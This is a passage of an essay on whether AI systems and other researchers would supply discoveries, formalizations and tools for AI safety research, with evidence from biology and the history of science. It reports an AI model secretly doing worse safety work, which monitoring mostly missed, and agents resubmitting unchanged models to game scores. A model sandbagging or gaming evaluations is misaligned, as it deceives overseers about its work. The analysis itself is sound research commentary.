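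The human standard is also less reliable than the 77 percent figure suggests. Before the discussions, and with judgments counted regardless of confidence, the researchers agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time. Some had misread a proposal, while others disagreed about which techniques would work or what mattered most. Nobody carried out the proposals to see who was right. The low scores therefore show that the models can't predict what experienced researchers prefer, which is only indirect evidence that the models choose badly.

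One of the models' weaknesses looks fixable. They gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, although they were instructed not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, similarly complains that GPT-6.2 Astra struggles to work out what its user wanted, although it solves extremely hard problems.

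A model can be good at choosing experiments and bad at judging proposals because only the first task gives it feedback. An agent trying to reduce sycophancy can run an experiment, see the score and change its approach within the hour, so a poor first choice wastes only half an hour of computing. An agent judging whether sycophancy deserves more attention than attacks on monitoring systems gets no such feedback, and the answer may depend on what AI systems are like in several years. Judging this well also requires knowing what researchers have tried and found disappointing, much of which they never publish.

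Even on tasks with feedback, choosing experiments well doesn't guarantee a new idea. For each alignment failure, the agents tended to settle on one approach that was already dominant in the literature. In two extra runs, on sycophancy and power seeking, Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge rated as novel enough. The judge rated the winning methods more novel than the researchers' ideas, and they did at least as well on the benchmarks as methods from ordinary runs. In a separate test with simulated conversations, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

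So agents can produce less familiar methods when asked. But on the ten failures they could mostly succeed by combining and tuning published methods, and they may do much worse on a well-stated problem whose solution hasn't been published.

### Noticing and stating new problems

There is little direct evidence that AI systems notice new safety problems or are the first to state them precisely. That doesn't prove they can't, since researchers seldom report where an idea came from and the most capable models are only months old.

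Guan and colleagues, the cryptographers who used rewinding for oversight, give the most informative disclosure. They used AI to write large parts of their code, draft and edit sections of the paper, look for errors, survey the literature and help with calculations. But they say they did the formalization themselves, with the theoretical model and the construction "developed solely by the authors".

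AI had a larger part in *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), a post from a training program for AI safety researchers. It defines new kinds of equilibrium for agents whose present and future selves work against each other. Its author says the mathematics was "developed with substantial AI assistance". The subject came from the author's earlier model of self-sabotage, so apparently a person noticed the problem and AI helped state it precisely.

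That division may become common. Systems that can disprove a central conjecture in geometry can probably handle the mathematics in most AI safety problem statements, including the 2015 shutdown paper. Deciding what the statement should require is much harder. A research system would not have learned from any score that the conditions for safe shutdown should cover an agent's successors; someone had to imagine an agent that obeyed the shutdown button but built others that didn't.

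AI systems already detect kinds of failure that people have described to them. In Anthropic's study of the ten alignment failures, people told a monitor to search the records of 1,601 attempts for cheating, and a second review confirmed 39 cases. In most of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Finding the cases by hand would have taken people a very long time. Chen and colleagues suggest going further by training a model to predict which new failures the next generation of systems will have, or by building a program that turns a few examples of a new failure into a full test for it. The program would automate much of the step from discovery to infrastructure, and it seems more realistic than the predictive model because a person would still supply the examples.

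In December 2025, Baig and colleagues ran a small blind trial that is the nearest thing to a test of whether AI can propose worthwhile safety problems. They generated 40 proposals with an AI system, picked the best two, and entered them among proposals by professional researchers for a fellowship program. One came last and the other came 37th out of 74. None of the people choosing noticed that an AI had written them. The middling rank is respectable, but it came only after people had discarded 38 of the 40 proposals. The models available by late 2026 were considerably stronger than those available for the trial.

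### When the work is worse than it looks

AI systems may also supply less than they appear to. Aleksandr Bowkis, Irving and two colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that automated research could lead people to believe that a dangerously misaligned system is safe, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the research. On tasks that are hard to check, people may miss the agents' mistakes. For example, a badly chosen definition of honesty might look fine for years because, unlike a wrong proof about 3-SAT, it has no specific error that someone can point to.

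Agents may also put less effort into safety research than into other work. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research tasks without disclosing it, and that the company's monitoring had mostly missed this. Counting agents, or the hours they run, could therefore overstate their contribution to safety research.

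## Whether others would supply each kind: arguments and evidence from other sciences

The history of corrigibility, oversight and interpretability research includes only the contributions somebody made. Nobody can list the problems no one noticed or the tools no one built, so this history may make all three kinds of contribution look easier to obtain than they are. General arguments about what researchers neglect, and measurements from older sciences, can partly correct for this.

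### Problems that leaders don't understand

Wei Dai's case for discovery, in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), depends on how companies decide to release AI systems. He calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and illegible if it is obscure, difficult or in a common blind spot. He assumes that leaders are unlikely to allow a release while a legible problem looks unsolved, so solving one brings the release closer and leaves less time to work on the illegible ones.

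Suppose a company will release a system as soon as it has solved every problem its leaders know about. They know of two problems, which will take one year and three years to solve, but not of a third, which will take five. The company will release the system after three years, with the third problem unsolved. A researcher who cuts the three-year problem to two years only brings that release forward by a year. A researcher who gets the leaders to understand the third problem delays the release until year five, when all three are solved.

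Wei Dai concludes that making an illegible problem, one that leaders can't see, legible to them is almost as good as solving it. He adds that such problems are more likely to be obscure to researchers and funders, and so more likely to be neglected. The work he recommends includes both discovering problems and explaining ones that a few researchers already know about.

Several commenters rejected the assumption about leaders. In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by the company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler", and about a week later the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI. Another commenter expected competition to make companies deploy a system even after someone had shown them a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. Wei Dai replied that the argument still works for problems that would delay a release. This narrows the conclusion considerably, because explaining a problem to leaders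 is then worth much only if they would act on it.

A further objection was that many obscure problems "will have been neglected for good reason", so the argument could draw scarce researchers away from urgent work. The post gave no examples, because readers would probably dismiss a truly illegible problem as unreal. Wei Dai later published a list, and says that some of its entries have become more widely understood. Still, neglect suggests that nobody else will take a problem up soon, but also that it may not be worth taking up, because a real problem that few people can see looks much like one that doesn't exist.

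The argument's history gives a little evidence of how soon others would have made it. Wei Dai was amazed that nobody seemed to have written it down in two or three decades of work on AI risk. A commenter pointed to a 2023 talk by Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, that contains much of the same reasoning in other terms. Others said that people were already acting on it. So several people had come close to making the argument, but the moderator who featured the post had never heard it. This fits Merton's point that somebody often has to repeat an idea that went unnoticed the first time.

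Another commenter suggested that simple ideas can wait so long because there are far more possible next steps in research than there are researchers, so nobody tries most of the easy ones. Specialists still find very difficult results, such as the best algorithms for factoring large numbers, because many of them work on the same problems for years. If this is right, we shouldn't assume that an idea was about to occur to someone else just because it looks obvious afterwards.

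### Problems that become obvious later

Many problems become obvious once AI systems display them. In the discussion of Wei Dai's post, one commenter suggested that researchers who study current systems expect this to happen with most alignment problems, and mentioned the release of ChatGPT and reports of psychosis among chatbot users. Another commenter argued that the best time to work on a problem is just before AI becomes dangerous, because by then people can produce the problem in experiments.

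The value of noticing a problem early then depends on how long it takes to solve. If a failure appears in ordinary products two years before it could do serious harm, an early warning adds little when researchers need one year to fix it, but a great deal when they need five. An early argument may also be the only warning of a failure that a capable system hides, or of one that first appears as a disaster.

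Some failures are visible only to people with access to unreleased models. Sumner, for example, rewrote Bun with a model that Anthropic had not yet released, so nobody outside the company could have noticed anything odd about the model. Outsiders can't report such a model's misbehavior until the release, and may never see it if the company trains it away first. But the first person inside a company to notice a problem is probably easier to replace, since many colleagues use the same model. How long outsiders wait to learn of the problem depends less on who notices it than on whether the company publishes it.

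### Rare skills and weak rewards

Formalization may be the contribution others are least likely to make, because it requires two kinds of knowledge. Someone has to understand the safety problem well enough to know what a solution must achieve, and know some branch of mathematics well enough to write that down. If 50 of 1,000 researchers have the first kind of knowledge, 50 have the second, and the two are unrelated, only two or three people would have both. Irving had both when he connected debate with complexity theory. Two people with one kind each could do the work together, but they would have to meet and realize that they had something to discuss.

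The AI safety researcher Hendrycks co-wrote a survey of open problems that gives four alignment directions concrete enough for experiments and says that many other alignment problems "have yet to be concretized". One of the four is teaching models to make moral decisions. One criticism the survey lists is that doing this well requires a course or two in normative ethics, which few researchers have taken.

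The rewards for stating a problem are weak too, because a paper that poses a problem without solving it can look unfinished. Mathematicians give more credit for posing problems. Bernhard Riemann and Paul Erdős are famous partly for problems they left to others, and Erdős offered money for solutions to many of his. Weak rewards therefore seem to be a custom that funders can change, as AISI did for oversight when it offered grants along with its list of problems. It is much harder to quickly train people with the right combination of knowledge.

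However, a wrong statement of a problem may be worse than none. The survey's criticisms include the possibility that researchers who are weak in ethics will produce poor but influential work. In the discussion of Wei Dai's post, John Wentworth made the related complaint that progress on the visible part of a problem often makes the hidden part worse. His main example was training models on people's ratings of the models' answers.

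Wrong problem statements also last longer than wrong solutions. In early 1953 Linus Pauling and Robert Corey published an incorrect three-stranded model of DNA. James Watson and Francis Crick published the double helix about two months later, and X-ray evidence could show which model was right. A problem statement usually contains no prediction that an experiment could refute, so people learn that it is wrong by working on it, as Anthropic's researchers did when they spent months trying to build networks without superposition.

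An exact statement at least makes its errors easier to find, as Thorstad's criticism of Thornley's model showed. The greater danger is probably statements that are exact enough to direct people's work but that nobody examines as closely.

People can also start work on some problems before anyone has stated them exactly. Newcomers often hold back because they suspect they have misunderstood the real difficulty, and an informal description can be enough to reassure them. The story of the diamond in the vault attracted 197 proposals without defining what it means for a model to know something. So although few people have the skills to formalize a problem, an informal description can sometimes achieve part of what a formal one would.

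### Tools that mostly benefit other people

Economists call something a public good when its owner can't easily keep others from using it and one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. Published software and datasets roughly fit this description. Suppose a software library takes 26 weeks to write and saves each of 200 researchers one week a year. Together they save 200 weeks a year, but whoever writes it needs 26 years to save as much time as the writing took, so each of them does better by waiting for someone else to write it.

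Biologists face a physical version of this problem because they often need the same cells or bacteria that a colleague used. A scientist with the only sample can ask for co-authorship in exchange for sharing it, and may prefer that nobody else look for errors. Biological resource centers store these materials, check their identity and supply them to other researchers. The checks matter because, from the 1960s to the 1990s, cells derived from one patient, Henrietta Lacks, contaminated dozens of supposedly different cell lines.

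People may not learn how useful a material is until long after its discovery. *A Penny for your Quotes?* (Furman and Stern, 2007) gives the example of a bacterium that Thomas Brock found in Yellowstone National Park in 1967. Sixteen years later, Kary Mullis conceived of PCR, a method of copying DNA. PCR relies on an enzyme from that bacterium, so someone had to keep the bacterium available in the meantime.

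Important materials are more likely both to end up in one of these centers and to attract citations, so it is hard to measure what the centers themselves contribute. Furman and Stern (2011), in *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, addressed this problem by studying materials that changed institutions for reasons unrelated to their importance. They followed 108 articles whose materials moved from less accessible collections to the American Type Culture Collection in Virginia, the largest resource center in the world, and compared them with 108 similar articles whose materials stayed as accessible as before.

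Dizikes (2012), in *How research goes viral*, reports that citations rose by 57 to 135 percent after the move. The increase was 70 percent for articles in leading journals and 116 percent for those in lesser-known ones, perhaps because scientists had been less willing to trust the latter without seeing the materials.

Furman and Stern also compared costs. They took $10,000 as a high estimate for adding one deposit, and $2,400 as a low estimate of what American university biology spent per citation. The result depends heavily on how many extra citations a deposit brings:

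| Extra citations per deposit | Cost per extra citation | Times cheaper than university research |
|---|---|---|
| 36.8 | $272 | 8.8 |
| 13.9 | $719 | 3.3 |
| 8.1 | $1,235 | 1.9 |

Their slides give ratios of about 3 to 10, somewhat higher than this division does. Even at the lowest ratio, funders seem to have spent too little on access, since they could have gained more by moving money from new experiments to resource centers. This is better evidence of scarcity than the rise in citations alone, which shows how much a tool helps but not whether someone else would have provided it. Some of the extra citations may also have gone to other articles otherwise.

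People may not contribute to a data collection even after someone has paid for it. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and similar molecules, opened in 1971 with seven structures. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, recount that its organizers tried direct requests, public cajoling and prize drawings to get scientists to share their results. From the early 1990s, most journals required authors to deposit a structure before publishing it. The archive now has more than 150,000 structures.

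In AI, low prestige adds to the problem. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 people in India, the United States and four African countries who were building AI for purposes such as cancer diagnosis, farming and road safety. The researchers looked for "data cascades", in which a problem with the data causes further problems later. In one, developers used clean images to train a system to detect eye disease, and it failed on real images with specks of dust. In another, patrollers disputed a system's predictions of where poachers would strike, and the developers learned that most of the attacks were missing from its data.

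Of the people interviewed, 92 percent had experienced at least one cascade and 45.3 percent had experienced two or more. Some cascades took two or three years to appear. Participants said that papers about models brought jobs and prestige, whereas improvements to data were hard to track and earned little reward. Sambasivan and colleagues found participants partly through personal contacts and referrals and relied on what those participants reported, so the 92 percent is not an estimate for AI in general. Still, these people neglected data their own projects depended on, and they would have even less reason to build a dataset that mainly helps strangers.

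The public-goods argument is weaker when one user is large enough to justify building a tool for itself. In the library example, an organization with forty researchers saves forty weeks of work a year and recovers the time spent building the library in about eight months. Releasing it then takes relatively little work and lets outsiders find bugs.

This helps explain two widely used safety tools. In May 2024 AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, released Inspect, free software for testing language models. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, which has one AI model hold conversations designed to provoke bad behavior in another, and a third model score the conversations. Petri runs on Inspect. Both organizations needed to test models anyway, and both gain when others use the same methods.

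But large organizations don't release everything they build. Anthropic, for example, kept its tool Garcon internal. They also build for their own needs, which seldom include giving outsiders access to the internals of closed models or paying people to spend half an hour on each of a set of questions too hard for them. Upkeep is also undersupplied, in biology as well as AI. *The challenges faced by living stock collections in the USA* says that collections of living organisms are particularly difficult to sustain over the long term, even though they clearly make research more useful. Cheap AI-written code removes much of the public-goods problem for ordinary software but does little for other kinds of tools.

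### How often scientists duplicate one another

Lists of multiple discoveries can't show how often discoveries are duplicated, because they leave out discoveries that only one person made. This limit applies to Merton's list of 264 cases and to the 1,434 that the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton had after a decade of searching.

Hill and Stein could calculate how often separate teams work on the same protein structure. Scientists upload each structure to the Protein Data Bank around the time they submit their paper, and the archive usually keeps it hidden for two to six months, until publication. If a second team uploads the same or a very similar structure during that time, neither team could have copied the other's entry. For example, teams in California and the Netherlands uploaded almost identical structures a week apart in 2013. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and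 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or about 5 percent.

The 5 percent figure is a minimum, because it omits rivals who were a year behind and those who gave up before uploading anything. It also comes from a field where nearly everyone agrees on the question and how to answer it. It therefore measures how often people duplicate solutions to precisely stated problems, and is little evidence of how often they would notice or formalize the same problem.

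Structural biologists greatly overestimate the risk that a rival will publish first. The 822 whom Hill and Stein surveyed put that risk, between submission and publication, at 27 percent on average, while the actual figure was about 3 percent. This supports the earlier doubt about Brooke's argument, which takes scientists' hurry as evidence that someone else is close. The comparison doesn't show how many of their results others would have reached within a few years, a much longer period.

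Scientists also duplicate some projects more than others. According to Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom*, the most promising projects attract the most teams, which then rush. Kellogg Insight (2025) reports that scientists in the most competitive races uploaded their protein structures two months faster than those working on lower-priority proteins, and that the quality was significantly lower. So someone else will probably soon do the work that everyone agrees is important, but perhaps not well.

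Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found the same unevenness across many fields. If every discovery had the same average number of discoverers, the counts would follow a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for independent random events. With an average of one, only about one discovery in 270 would have five or more discoverers. In all four of their datasets, which include Merton's and Simonton's lists, discoveries with many discoverers were more common than they would be under a Poisson distribution. The delay for a particular problem can therefore be very different from the average for "science" or even for "formalization".

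They also conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right conditions, but their largest analysis is weak evidence for this. It relies on the disruption index, which is high when later papers cite a paper without citing the work it was based on. The researchers took 12,564 influential papers with high scores and treated those that shared a most-cited reference as multiple discoveries. But two papers can replace the same older work without being substitutes for each other.

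A count based on the index can also miss real duplicates. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, show that if two papers announce the same discovery and one cites the other, that citation can change a score from the maximum of 1 to the minimum of −1. Their own method compares the research that came before and after each paper. The ten papers on which it disagreed most with the index all belonged to simultaneous breakthroughs. In some cases separate papers had reached the same conclusion independently, and in others the same authors had published one study in two parts. Even a better method therefore has to separate independent discoveries from single studies published in parts.

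None of these studies directly compares discovery, formalization and infrastructure. The closest result is in the supplement by Li and colleagues. They used a language model to classify influential papers as innovations in theory or in method, and counted mathematical formalization as method. Theories tended to replace earlier work after a shorter wait than methods did. For example, Stanley Milgram published his study of how few acquaintances separate two strangers in 1967, but Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz didn't publish a general mathematical model of such networks until 1998.

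This is doubtful evidence that formalization is slow, because the classification is questionable. The model counted Turing's 1937 paper on computable numbers as theory, although it replaced a vague idea of a mechanical procedure with an exact definition. His case also shows why the time before a contribution is weak evidence of how much later it would have come without the person who made it. The paper came six years after the work by Gödel that it replaced, but Alonzo Church had published an equivalent result by a different method in 1936. Without Turing, mathematicians would still have had Church's answer, but they would have lacked Turing's much more convincing definition, which persuaded Gödel when Church's had not.

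### What applies to a small, fast field

AI safety has far fewer researchers than structural biology, but they still sometimes duplicate each other's work because they are spread unevenly over its problems. Two groups extracted features from language models within 19 days of each other, while nobody else is known to have written down the five requirements for shutdown. This looks like the uneven pattern in other sciences, so the number of people already working on a topic is probably a better guide to how long others would take to make a contribution than the kind of contribution is.

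The duplication rate measured in structural biology is hard to apply to AI safety because the fields differ in secrecy. In Hill and Stein's survey, 80 percent of structural biologists said they rarely or never circulate results before a journal publishes them. Many AI safety researchers post early drafts online, so others can drop a similar project or join it before much work is duplicated. Little visible duplication there wouldn't show that few people could have done the same work. Unpublished work inside AI companies is closer to the biologists' situation.

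The biological evidence applies best to tools that already exist. Furman and Stern measured the effect of making existing materials easier to get, which is more like releasing an internal tool than building a new one. Releasing a software tool probably has an effect in the same direction, but the size may differ. A cell line needs storage and testing, while copying a program costs almost nothing, although someone still has to maintain the original.

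Speed matters most for how much usefulness is lost to a given delay. The effect of depositing biological materials grew over time, and Brock's bacterium was still valuable after sixteen years. Biologists would have lost very little of the bacterium's useful life to a year's delay, but GPQA stayed hard enough for the best models for less than a year.
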